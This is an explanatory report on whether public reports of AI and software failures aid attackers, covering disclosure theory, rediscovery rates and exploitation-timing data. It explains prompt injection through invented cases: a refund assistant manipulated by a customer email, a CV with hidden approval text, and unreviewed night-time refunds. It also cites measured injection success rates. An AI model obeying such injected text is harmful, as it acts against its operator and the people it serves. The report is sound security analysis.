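# Public reports of AI system failures as reconnaissance for attackers

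## What public reports of AI failures contain and who reads them

A failure report is any public statement that an AI system went wrong, even if it gives few details. Companies publish security notices, programmers file bugs, customers complain on forums, and employees post that nobody at work checks the AI's answers. People mostly write these reports to get a problem fixed or to warn other users, but anyone can read them, including someone who wants to make the same system go wrong on purpose. In February 2026, for example, an attack on the coding assistant Cline came soon after a researcher publicly described a weakness in it.

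Reconnaissance is the gathering of information about a target before an attack. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue separates active scanning, in which the attacker probes the target's machines, from searches of public material. That material includes social media, code repositories, the target's own website and security companies' reports on earlier attacks. A company can log scans of its servers, but it cannot see who has read a complaint about it on Reddit, so the effect of any single report is hard to prove.

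### The vocabulary of disclosure

Most of the terms come from ordinary software security, and they can be introduced through one Windows flaw, whose path to public knowledge McNeil, Czejdo and colleagues (2013) traced in *PACE*. Someone announced a possible vulnerability on Twitter and a public mailing list. A vulnerability is a weakness that a person can use on purpose to make a system do what its operator forbids. Other researchers confirmed the flaw, and then an exploit appeared, which is code or a method that uses a vulnerability. This exploit was a proof of concept, built only to demonstrate the flaw, but other people soon improved it. After some delay, the flaw entered the CVE catalogue, the public list of software vulnerabilities, as CVE-2013-3660. After that, Microsoft released a patch, which is a change that removes the vulnerability. A patch protects only the users who install it.

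A zero-day attack uses a flaw that has no patch yet, and an n-day attack uses one after the patch is out. Anyone who used the Windows flaw between the tweet and Microsoft's fix was therefore carrying out a zero-day attack, even though the flaw was already public. Some researchers instead count from the day the flaw becomes public, and would call this an n-day attack. The exposure window is the time during which an attacker can still use a flaw against a given system, and it stays open on a computer whose owner never installs updates.

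Whoever announced the Windows flaw practised full disclosure, publishing everything at once whether or not a fix exists. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. If several companies need the early warning, they may agree on an embargo and stay silent until a set date. According to *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, an explainer by CERT/CC, the oldest coordinator of software vulnerabilities, supporters of full disclosure argue that customers deserve to know about faults in what they buy and can then press the maker to fix them. CERT/CC itself prefers coordination, because quick publication without a remedy leaves the public open to attack. It also describes a middle course, limited disclosure, in which the finder announces the flaw but withholds technical details to slow down anyone who wants to build an exploit.

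### Four channels

Suppose a travel company runs an AI assistant that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. The company, the assistant and the four reports below are invented.

Software developers keep public lists of known problems beside their code, and outsiders can add to them. On the list for the assistant's email component, a programmer writes that version 3.2 passes attachment text to the AI model as though the company's own staff had written it. The more serious reports of this sort often end up in the CVE catalogue. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) put the number of organisations that may issue CVE identifiers at more than 530, and GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, had alone published more than 7,000 in 2026 by August. Participants at a forum of the CVE Program (2026) attributed part of the growth in reports to AI tools that find flaws, and warned that more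 reports do not necessarily mean more risk.

Reports on user forums are less orderly. For example, a customer of the travel company writes on Reddit that the assistant refunded a flight they had already taken, and pastes in the full email that got the refund.

Incident databases collect cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Some researchers argue that these databases should handle accidents and attacks separately. An entry might read: "Travel firm's assistant paid refunds to customers who were owed none. Source: local newspaper." The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, gathers its cases from news stories in a similar way. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared nine such collections, with counts updated to June 2025. Only three held cases that a reader could reproduce, and only those three took submissions directly from the people who had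 found the problems.

Staff also report failures publicly. An employee of the travel company writes on a job-review site that the refund assistant approves whatever reaches the claims inbox at night, when nobody reviews its decisions, and that management has known since spring. An outsider could test the assistant for weeks without learning that nobody checks it at night. MITRE's catalogue also has entries for this kind of knowledge, since attackers look for an organisation's working hours and its employees' roles.

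### Four levels of detail

CERT/CC points out that some disclosures only warn of a general problem in a piece of software while others include a working example of an attack. Two steps lie between those ends, which gives four levels:

1. that something is wrong;
2. where it is wrong;
3. why it is wrong;
4. a working recipe.

The database entry about the travel company is at level 1. The employee's post is at level 2 because it points to the claims inbox at night but doesn't explain how the assistant works. The programmer's bug report, which gives the cause, is at level 3, and the Reddit post with the full email is at level 4.

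Those placements apply only to the examples. A forum user who writes "it refunded me twice, weird" stays at level 1, while many bug reports reach level 4 because developers ask for the exact steps that reproduce a fault. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a CVE record to name at least one affected product and, once the issuer can determine it, the type or cause of the flaw, so a record normally reaches level 3, if only in outline. The record must also link to another public page on the flaw, which may contain much more detail. McNeil and colleagues found that usually no single source had all the facts about a flaw, and that discussion in emails, tweets, Reddit comments and blog posts often supplied important details. A patient reader can sometimes assemble a level 3 account from several people's level 1 and level 2 remarks.

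The details that help an attacker are often the ones the maker needs. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) uses the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects a filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is nearly useless to the company that runs it. A report that describes an easy way to get past the filter is useful to the company, and would be useful to a spammer for the same reason.

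### Who reads them

Defenders read this material and also process it with software. PACE, a program McNeil and colleagues built, extracted the names of vulnerable software and the effects of attacks from ordinary online text so that security analysts would not have to wait for the databases to be updated.

Attackers have the same opportunity. According to MITRE's *Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis*, an attacker who has chosen an AI system as a target will probably look for academic papers and existing attack code for that class of model. Attackers can also use AI services to collect and sort public information at scale, and MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) names two hacking groups that have done so. APT42 used language models to search for official email addresses and research possible business partners, and Kimsuky used them to identify think tanks, government bodies and experts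 to deceive. Both groups were looking for people and organisations, so neither example is evidence that attackers search for reports of AI failures, though the same tools would work for that.

### Bugs in the software and weaknesses in the model

An AI product is a model with ordinary software around it. In the travel company's assistant, the software fetches the emails, combines them with the company's instructions, passes the result to the model and carries out the refund if the model calls for one. The model only turns text into more text. Either part can fail, and the chances of fixing a failure depend heavily on which part it is in.

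In SQL injection, a classic software flaw, an attacker types text into a field on a web page and the database behind the page runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database can never treat the data as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that the flaw is now rare on websites, though only after a decade of break-ins.

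Prompt injection looks similar. The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, and the system follows them. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. But a language model has no separate channel for data. It receives one run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing marks the recruiter's words as instructions and the candidate's as content. Developers can train the model to favour the recruiter's words, which helps. Blocking known phrases helps less, because an attacker can keep rewording the same trick. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises developers to limit the damage with safeguards outside the model, such as giving a model that is reading a stranger's email no more permissions than the stranger has.

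AI companies broadly agree that prompt injection is hard to eliminate. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company repairs an AI agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find new injections, retrained the agent against them, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and repeated the process. The company expects this to make attacks harder, but says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Later reporting is consistent with that judgement. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, June 2026) quotes a security researcher who still called it an "unresolved problem", and *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reports that training on more attacks had left agents easier to hijack.

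A weakness in a model's behaviour is better described by a rate than by a yes or no. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. The software around the model evidently matters a great deal, and an attack that works about one time in six is far more useful to a persistent attacker than that rate suggests.

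Different products also share these weaknesses. Bieringer and colleagues observe that attacks on AI are generally independent of the particular model, whereas a software bug is usually in a specific piece of code. Companies also adapt the same general-purpose model to many uses. If a certain kind of email can manipulate the travel company's assistant, it may well work on a rival's too, and the rival may never hear of the report. But specialists already know that virtually every model has weaknesses of this kind, so reporting only that an assistant is open to prompt injection gives an attacker almost no new information.

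The CVE catalogue suits software bugs better than failures of AI models. Under its rules, issuers may not refuse an identifier merely because a product involves AI, but getting past an inherently imperfect detection method normally does not count as a vulnerability. On that reading, many jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) would receive no identifier. NVIDIA, which has a stake because it sells AI hardware and software, argues that identifiers should usually be assigned to the frameworks and applications around a model.

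Coordinated disclosure is harder still, because it depends on waiting for a fix. CERT/CC warns in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that knowledge of a vulnerability can strengthen attackers when the people running the system cannot fix it. That situation is usually temporary for a software bug but may be permanent for a weakness in behaviour, and Bieringer and colleagues treat how best to disclose such weaknesses as an open question.

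Real failures often mix the two. The travel company can correct the component that mislabels attachments and require a human to approve every refund above a certain sum. After that, the email on Reddit might still fool the model now and then, but an attacker would make less money from it.

### Two questions for the evidence

An attack that follows a public report is, by itself, weak evidence that the report caused it. The attacker may have already known about the flaw or found it independently, which security researchers call rediscovery. A report's effect is the difference between the number of attacks that followed it and the number that would have happened anyway. Nobody can observe the second number directly, so estimating the effect requires comparisons, such as attack rates before and after publication, or experiments in which attackers receive more or less detail about the same flaw.

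To judge whether a public report speeds up repair, researchers should compare it with a private report to the maker, which may lead to the same patch without informing anyone else. For a software bug, they can count the days until the patch appears and until users install it. For a weakness in a model, repair means a lower success rate or less damage per success, and the weakness may never be fully fixed. How much a report helps the maker or an attacker could also depend on its level of detail. A maker might need to know why an assistant fails before it can do anything useful, while an attacker with time to experiment might need to know only where it fails.

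## Theory: when publishing a weakness helps attackers more than defenders

Several theorists have modelled whether a public report helps attackers or defenders more. Their answers differ because they make different assumptions about what attackers already know and how well defenders can respond.

### Secrecy and the first attack

Programmers often say there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system should withstand people who know how it works. The Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" reflects the competing view that disclosure helps the enemy. Peter Swire, a law professor and former privacy adviser in the Clinton administration, tried to work out when each view is right.

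Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, imagines a homeowner who digs a pit in a path and covers it with leaves. The pit may well stop the first trespasser, but one who gets past it will step around it next time, and can tell friends or post its location on the internet. Secrecy works best against first-time attacks and becomes less effective when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn.

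Attacking a walled city was slow and dangerous, so besiegers made few attempts, but a hacker can probe a company's network thousands of times with little effort or risk. Swire also describes a software maker that sets traps on eleven of the twelve routes into its program, so that taking a wrong route permanently freezes the user's copy. The traps would deter an attacker with one copy, but an attacker with many copies can ruin a few, find the safe route and publish it, much as video game players publish walkthroughs.

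Secrecy can still help protect computers in some conditions. Defenders can make attackers' knowledge outdated by changing passwords or shipping software in many slightly different versions. Hidden monitoring also survives repeated attacks, because intruders who never notice it learn nothing about it. Swire's interviews with security specialists suggested that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly, since many attackers follow a script and get stuck if one step fails. And if defenders have already patched every hole they can, announcing one that remains tells more attackers about it without improving the defence.

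*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) uses two variables, how much publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Open-source programmers assume that publishing a flaw helps defenders a lot and attackers very little. Publishing the location of a minefield does the reverse. A warning about a new kind of fraud might help both sides a lot, and repeating common knowledge helps neither.

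Swire ranks these effects as high or low but doesn't quantify them. Shostack, in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that defenders will struggle to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and that a defender who guesses too low will wrongly expect a secret to last for weeks. Swire agreed that this is often hard to estimate.

### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* gives a formula for one of these effects. When a researcher is the first to find a flaw in widely used software and tells the maker, the maker releases a patch and an announcement together. Attackers who had never heard of the flaw then learn of it and attack users who have not installed the patch. Rescorla calls the damage from these attacks the public cost.

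If the researcher stays silent, perhaps nobody else ever finds the flaw and it does no damage. But there is some probability, *p*, that an attacker finds it. That attacker uses it quietly for a while, which adds a private cost, until somebody notices. Then the maker issues a patch and the public phase follows anyway. Telling the maker reduces the expected damage only if

*p* × (private cost + public cost) > public cost.

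If the public phase would do 100 units of damage and the private phase 25, *p* must be above 100/125, or 80%. Whenever the private phase would do less damage than the public phase, *p* must be above one half. Rescorla thought that fewer attackers would take part in the private phase, though they might choose more valuable targets.

Rescorla then argued that *p* is small. Records for four operating system releases showed no clear sign that flaws were running out, which suggests there are so many that two searchers seldom find the same one. Even if rediscovery were certain, it might be years away, and most people would rather suffer harm later than now. Disclosure therefore seemed to do more harm than good, even when a patch was released the same day. Rescorla made exceptions for research into new kinds of flaw and for flaws that attackers are already using, where publication brings an immediate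 benefit.

The obvious reply was to measure rediscovery. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, looked at 182 flaws for which Microsoft had credited outside finders between 2002 and 2004. For 14 of them, or 7.7%, at least two people had found the flaw independently. Later researchers made further estimates, the first two of them from much larger samples:

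- Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a rate of 12.7% across more than 2,600 flaws, with 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android.
- Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, found 8.6% for released versions of Chromium, the code underlying Chrome, and 9.3% for Firefox.
- CyberScoop reported a RAND estimate of under 6% for a set of about 200 zero-days.

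These figures show that rediscovery is too common to ignore, but they don't satisfy Rescorla's inequality alone. If the chance of rediscovery is 7.7%, private attacks would have to do twelve times as much damage as public ones. However, the studies of Microsoft and the browsers rely on duplicate reports, which mostly stop once the maker fixes the flaw, while Rescorla's *p* covers the flaw's whole life. If the chance were 7.7% in every three months, it would reach about 80% after five years. That is probably too high, because obvious flaws attract most of the duplicates and an obscure one might stay unknown. The duplicates also come from researchers, and attackers may look for different things.

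AI tools have since made searching for flaws much cheaper. On the oss-sec mailing list (2026), where open-source developers discuss security, a developer at the software company Red Hat wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while embargoes were still in force. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test built on 95 real flaws that AI had discovered earlier, ten models together found 84 over forty runs. Three inexpensive models found 70 over twelve runs, for $66.

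Another test seems to contradict this. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the security company Echo had three leading models search the same open-source code. They produced 121 potential issues, only one of which was found by all three. But the models in *HoF-Bench* often missed a flaw on one run and caught it on another. Two people who each run one search may therefore find different flaws, while many attackers running many searches could find most of the flaws these models can detect.

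The case for early private warnings is weaker when vulnerabilities are easy to find. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on the release of AI models, easy discovery removes the head start that coordinated disclosure gives defenders. Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, goes further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), and thinks that attackers no longer need to read an announcement because they can ask their own model to find the vulnerability.

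But Valsorda also says the hard part is now working out which of a model's many suggestions are real, and that attackers probably have the same difficulty. A public report confirms one flaw for them. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents started with a rough idea of what a flaw was about and found it before its public patch. Vague reports may therefore be more useful to attackers than they used to be, even though attackers can now find more flaws on their own.

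### Who can use the knowledge

Rescorla's *p* covers all attackers as one group. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) sort them by ability in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Publication does little for the most capable attackers, who would have made the discovery themselves, or for people who cannot apply what they read. It most helps those in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

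Publishing a weakness helps attackers who could not have found it themselves but can exploit it once they read about it. The level of detail affects which attackers these are. A working recipe helps people with almost no skill, while an explanation of the cause mainly helps people who can build the rest of the attack. AI tools probably shift this group towards less skilled attackers, because more people can find flaws without a report and more can turn an explanation into an attack.

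Shevlane and Dafoe also note that defenders may gain little from publication if they already knew about the problem, if there is no good defence against it, or if the defence is hard to distribute. A website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor at once, but when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locking system. Defenders gain even less from published nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge is no use for building bunkers.

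Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, in 2019. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from software security, for example that malicious people could build their own model anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the analogy was poor, because software is usually easy to patch and many of the things AI can exploit are not. For example, criminals had recently imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop recognising each other by voice. Their paper is about AI as a weapon, so its conclusion does not carry over directly to flaws in AI products, but the same questions about attackers and defences apply.

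They argue that the chance of attackers finding the knowledge themselves counts in favour of publishing. More contentiously, they exclude the chance that another researcher will publish it soon. Researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, so that they can't all use each other as an excuse. This is less convincing for a customer complaining on a forum, who has no influence over other customers and whose post may add very little to the hundred already there.

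### Why users might publish anyway

People who find flaws often run the affected software themselves, so they risk losses too. In *Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*, Nizovtsev and Thursby model them as players in a game who each try to minimise their own losses. In this model, public disclosure can be an equilibrium, meaning that no player would do better by changing strategy alone, and under some conditions it also benefits users as a whole.

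A user who finds a flaw and keeps quiet remains exposed to anyone who finds it later. Publishing invites attacks now, but it also gets more people working on a fix. If the fix comes quickly enough, a selfish user has reason to publish, and other users benefit too. In a later article, *To Disclose or Not?*, Nizovtsev and Thursby also consider users who write their own fixes or threaten to publish after a grace period. Everyone does better when users can easily write fixes, which is more likely when they can read the software's code.

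In theory, full disclosure is not always best. Ozment summarises a model by Arora and colleagues in which a coordinator sets the maker a deadline. In that model, neither immediate publication nor permanent silence is best, because makers patch too slowly without the threat of publication. In a model by Cavusoglu and colleagues, the best deadline depends on the difficulty of the patch, the risk and the users. If a flaw affects several makers, no deadline can guarantee that they will all fix it.

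### Attack rate times exposure window

The models share a simple structure. Publication usually raises the rate of attacks, and it may shorten the exposure window. If the rate is constant,

expected attacks = attacks per month × months of exposure.

Publication helps if it shortens the window by a larger factor than it raises the rate. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Case | Attacks per month | Months exposed | Expected attacks |
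|---|---|---|---|
| Kept quiet | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Published, fixed in three days | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Published, no fix | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Attackers already knew, kept quiet | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| Attackers already knew, published, no fix | 10 | 6 | 60 |

In the second row, publication multiplies the attack rate by 20 but divides the window by 60, so attacks fall from 3 to 1. Without a fix, the window stays the same and attacks rise twentyfold. If attackers already knew of the weakness, publishing without a fix raises attacks by only a quarter.

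The break-even point depends on how many attackers already know about the flaw. When few know, publication helps defenders more than attackers only if a fix arrives and users install it within 0.3 months, or about nine days. When many know, the limit is 4.8 months. The nine-day limit would be hard to meet, since in data from Atefi and colleagues the mean time to patch a flaw in a released version was about 81 days for Chromium and 74 for Firefox, although publication would probably have made the developers patch faster.

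A private report to the maker may lead to fewer attacks than either silence or publication. If the maker needs two months to write a patch however it hears about the flaw, immediate publication leads to 10 × 2 = 20 attacks. A private report leads to 0.5 × 2 = 1 attack while the maker works, and one more if users take three days to install the patch after the announcement, for a total of 2. If attackers already knew about the flaw, however, there would be 16 attacks during the two months of silence, and users would have no warning that might lead them to switch the product off.

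The constant attack rate is the weakest part of the formula. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* confirms that attacks on software spread faster after full disclosure, but Rescorla expects the rate to rise as knowledge spreads and then fall as people patch or attackers move on. The rate also depends on how much detail is public. Attacks tend to be rare when only a description is available and to jump once a tool appears. Suppose the published, unfixed flaw draws 10 attacks a month for two months and 2 a month for the next four. That makes 28 attacks, compared with 60 at a constant 10 a month. A fix after two months would prevent 8 attacks rather than the 40 predicted by a constant rate, so late fixes are worth less than the formula implies.

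The rate and the window also affect each other. Rescorla notes that administrators patch more diligently when they know attackers are using a flaw, which shortens the window. A large number of reports can lengthen it. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organisation's defences with repairs waiting in a queue, which grows when AI tools find flaws faster than staff can deal with them. How long one flaw stays open then depends on how many others people have reported.

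### What changes for AI systems

For AI systems, the theoretical models lead to conflicting conclusions about publication. The invented travel company's assistant reads customers' emails and issues refunds, so anyone can send it a hundred emails, see which ones produce a refund and tell other people. Swire expects secrecy to fail under those conditions. But prompt injection has no clean fix, so Swire's exception for defenders who have already done all they can also seems to apply, and Shevlane and Dafoe would count the lack of a fix heavily against publication.

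Much of the conflict goes away once one asks what a report adds to what attackers can learn by probing, and what the company could do with it. A patient attacker could have worked out an email that reliably wins a refund. Posting that email mainly helps people who lack the patience or skill to find it, and the company can block its wording without removing the weakness.

The lack of night-time refund review is different because attackers could not easily discover it by probing. Secrecy therefore protects it fairly well, and the company could fix it tomorrow by holding night-time refunds until morning. A private report to someone with the authority to do that is clearly better than a public one, unless the company ignores it. The component that mislabels attachments has an ordinary bug. Because the company runs the assistant on its own servers, one change protects every customer at once, which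 is an advantage over installed software.

The formula needs another factor for the weakness in the model itself, because repairs make attacks succeed less often without ending them. Suppose that after publication the company adds safeguards that stop three attacks in four, reducing the 60 successful attacks in the unfixed case to 15. That is still five times the 3 expected under silence, so publication has done harm. But if attackers already knew about the weakness, 48 attacks would have succeeded under silence, and publication has prevented more than two thirds of them. Whether publication helps or harms therefore depends on how many attackers were already using the weakness.

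Even when a system is easy to probe, its quiet rate depends on whether anyone bothers to. Plenty of people test the limits of a famous chatbot every day, so its quiet rate is probably high and another report about it adds little. But perhaps nobody has tried to cheat a small travel company's assistant. A vague complaint that it pays out refunds too easily could do more damage than a detailed report about the famous chatbot, because it could give attackers a reason to start.

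Shared weaknesses make the effect of publication even harder to judge. If the same trick works on other companies' assistants, a private report to the travel company leaves those companies uninformed. Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many of them and no way to inform them without also informing attackers. This describes companies building on the same general-purpose models fairly well. Publication would make the warning available to all of them, but it would also show attackers more targets. Whether it reduces attacks overall depends on how many of those companies read the warning and limit what their assistants can do.

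## Measured attacks before and after software flaws became public

The theoretical models depend on how many attacks a flaw attracts while it is secret and how many it attracts after it is published. Researchers have tried to measure both for ordinary software, using publication dates from the CVE catalogue and attacks recorded by security companies. Some studies compare flaws before and after publication, and others compare flaws disclosed in different ways. Others compare companies that suddenly began publishing far more flaws with companies that did not.

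### Early measurements

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, used honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, to count attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch and published flaws with one. On average, the patched flaws drew the most attacks. A patch can attract attacks because it reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the program before and after. When a maker patched a flaw that nobody had published, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. When the flaw was already public, a patch reduced attacks, at least at first.

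Honeypots mostly catch automated attacks that sweep the internet, and they miss spies who target a single company. Their data also leave out flaws that never came to light, because researchers can only recognise an attack on a secret flaw once they know about the flaw.

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) used the antivirus company Symantec's records of which files had appeared on 11 million computers, and when. They took malicious files that used known flaws and looked up when each file had first appeared. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before the flaws became public. Those early attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with an average of 312 days. After the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

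The 312 days show that secrecy did not protect the victims of these flaws. But the jump in attacks after publication suggests that Rescorla was right to expect fewer attackers before it. Even a rise anywhere near 100,000 times doesn't show that publication was disastrous, because attack volume is a poor measure of harm. Attempts against patched computers fail, while the handful of attackers who know a secret flaw can choose valuable victims who have no defence. Attackers were also already using all 18 flaws before publication, so these cases can't show how often publication attracts the first attacker.

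The backward search through old files reduces a bias that affects many other counts. Security companies usually learn to recognise an attack only after the flaw is public, so recorded attacks would rise at publication even if real ones did not. The search does not reduce this bias for attackers whose files nobody collected.

In a 2015 study, Mitra and Ransbotham compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws that went through limited disclosure. After full disclosure, the first attack came sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached a larger share of the possible targets. The total volume of attacks did not change. Full disclosure had a stronger effect when people were reporting many other flaws, perhaps because defenders were busy.

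Even if the total number of attacks stays the same, more of them succeed when they come earlier, because fewer users have installed a patch. Both groups of flaws became public in some form, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened if everyone had stayed silent.

### How many published flaws attackers use

Most published software flaws never draw a recorded attack. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, combined the CVE catalogue with two lists of flaws that attackers are known to have used, one from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and one from the security company VulnCheck. About one in sixty of the flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 had a recorded attack by late October 2026. The share was 2.4% for products of 13 mostly very large American organisations, 1.4% for 26 other large firms, 1.6% for Chinese firms and 1.5% for everyone else.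 The true share is higher, because the lists contain only attacks that somebody noticed and reported.

Those few flaws account for many break-ins. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates break-ins for clients. According to its report *M-Trends 2026* (2026), attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 32% of the 2025 cases where investigators could identify the method, more than by any other method.

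Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* (2024) reports Mandiant's figures for flaws disclosed in 2023. There were no known attacks on 58% of the flaws that received media coverage, or on 72% of those with at least one public exploit. The analysts concluded that media attention does not predict when attacks will come, and that the release of an exploit has no consistent relationship with their timing.

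In the same data, attackers used 42% of the flaws that the media covered and 28% of those with a public exploit. Attackers use between 1% and 2% of flaws in general, so publicity evidently goes along with a much higher chance of attack, although the two rates come from different data. Publicity helps predict which flaws attackers will use, but it is a poor guide to when they will use them.

It is unclear how much of this is due to publicity. Journalists write about some flaws because attackers are already using them, and both groups care most about widely used products. A flaw in a popular firewall would attract both even if neither influenced the other.

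Mandiant's analysts considered the difficulty of an attack and its value to the attacker better predictors of exploitation than publicity. Soon after an exploit appeared for a flaw in WooCommerce Payments, a plugin for online shops, attackers used it in automated campaigns. A flaw in Fortinet's firewall software also received immediate attention and public exploits, but attacks came much later. Attackers had to get past several layers of protection on each device, which took skill and patience. Both flaws had a public exploit, which is level 4 in the terms used here, but an exploit that works in a demonstration may need much more work before it succeeds against real targets.

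### What a negative time to exploit measures

Security companies often measure the speed of attackers by the mean time to exploit, the average number of days between the release of a patch and the first known attack. In Mandiant's series, the mean was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. Help Net Security gives two points in between, 32 days for 2021 and 2022 and five days for 2023.

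A negative mean indicates that, on average, the first attack came before the patch. An attack that comes a week before an announcement cannot be a reaction to it, so many of these attackers must have found the flaw themselves or learned of it privately.

Suppose attackers use ten flaws in a year. They attack seven of them 15 days before the patch and three of them 12 days after it. The mean time from patch to attack is (7 × −15 + 3 × 12) / 10 = −6.9 days, although the attackers who waited for the patch still needed 12 days. If nine of the ten are zero-days the next year, with the same delays, the mean falls to −12.3 days even though no attackers have become faster. Investigators could also lower the mean by finding an older trace of a single spying campaign.

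The real data for 2023 had a similar mixture. Of 138 flaws, attackers used 97 as zero-days and 41 as n-days. The mean was still positive, so late attacks on the 41 must have outweighed early attacks on the 97. For the n-days, the first attack was most likely to come within a month of the patch, and nearly all came within six months. The n-days are the group that matters for public reports, but a single mean doesn't show them separately.

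The number of zero-days has not risen steadily, either. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and says it may not see every case. The fall in the mean over those years therefore probably has other causes, such as attacks starting sooner after patches, attacks starting longer before patches, or fewer late attacks in the sample.

The mean also leaves out flaws that attackers never used, which are nearly all of them, so a mean of −7 days does not imply that attackers exploit the typical flaw a week before the software's maker fixes it.

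So the first attackers to use some flaws already know about them before any public report. A report can still bring in other attackers, who aren't counted in a statistic about the first attack. Mandiant describes a 2025 flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a business software platform, which at least four groups probably used before SAP issued a patch in April. Analysts then saw six more groups use it. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports a similar pattern for a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, which at least two groups used before the patch and three more used after it. Some of the later groups may have known about the flaws already and gone unnoticed, but the pattern agrees with the larger rises that Bilge and Dumitraş measured.

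### How far the dates can be trusted

All these measurements depend on knowing when attacks began. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, tried to establish from public records how long attackers had been able to use each flaw before a fix existed. They gathered 3,758 flaws with evidence of attacks. Nearly all had a publication date, but only 590 (15.7%) had any dated evidence of a patch, and most of those dates came from Red Hat and Microsoft. No record gave the date when someone reported the flaw to the software's maker, so the length of the private phase between that report and publication, which matters so much in the theory, was unknown for every flaw.

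The attack dates were even less reliable. For 2,401 of the flaws, or about 64%, the earliest evidence of an attack was the day a catalogue of exploited flaws listed the flaw. Another 875 dates came from direct observation, nearly all by Shadowserver Foundation honeypots, and 343 came from Telegram posts sorted by a language model. Catalogues also add entries in bulk. CISA's catalogue listed 287 flaws on its first day in November 2021, but attackers almost certainly did not begin using all of them that day. In all, 1,041 of the dates fell on days when a catalogue listed or imported a batch of flaws.

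Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also found outright errors. One of their data collectors had recorded the publication of an exploit as an attack, which affected 40% of the attack dates in their first measurement. This mistake would badly distort any study of disclosure, because every published demonstration would seem to have set off an attack. One catalogue had dated 11% of its listings to when the flaw became public, so attack and publication appeared to coincide.

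They corrected the errors, set aside the bulk dates and removed cases where the order of events was unclear. The patch came before the evidence of an attack in 307 of the remaining cases, and after it in 59, by a median of 7.6 days. For most of those 59, the attack date still came from a catalogue listing. Fewer than 2% of the original flaws therefore provided a usable measure of the time between an attack and a later fix.

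The same records suggest much slower attacks than Mandiant's data. Evidence of an attack appeared after publication for 2,389 flaws, with a median delay of 298 days, and before publication for only 69. Mandiant's analysts judged that attackers had used 70% of the flaws in their 2023 data before a patch was available. The public records cover many older flaws, and the two sources count from different events, but much of the 298 days is probably the time between an attack and its appearance in a catalogue. Mandiant's analysts acknowledged a milder version of this problem, calling their 2023 figures conservative because organisations rarely publish the date of a first attack, or give only the month or quarter.

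A few extreme cases can also distort a mean time to exploit, whether they are n-days that attackers picked up a year later or zero-days that attackers had long used in secret. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study by Householder and colleagues that found a similar effect in the time until exploit code is published. Among 3,164 flaws with public exploit code, the median time until the code appeared was two days, but the mean was 91 days because a minority of exploits came out very late.

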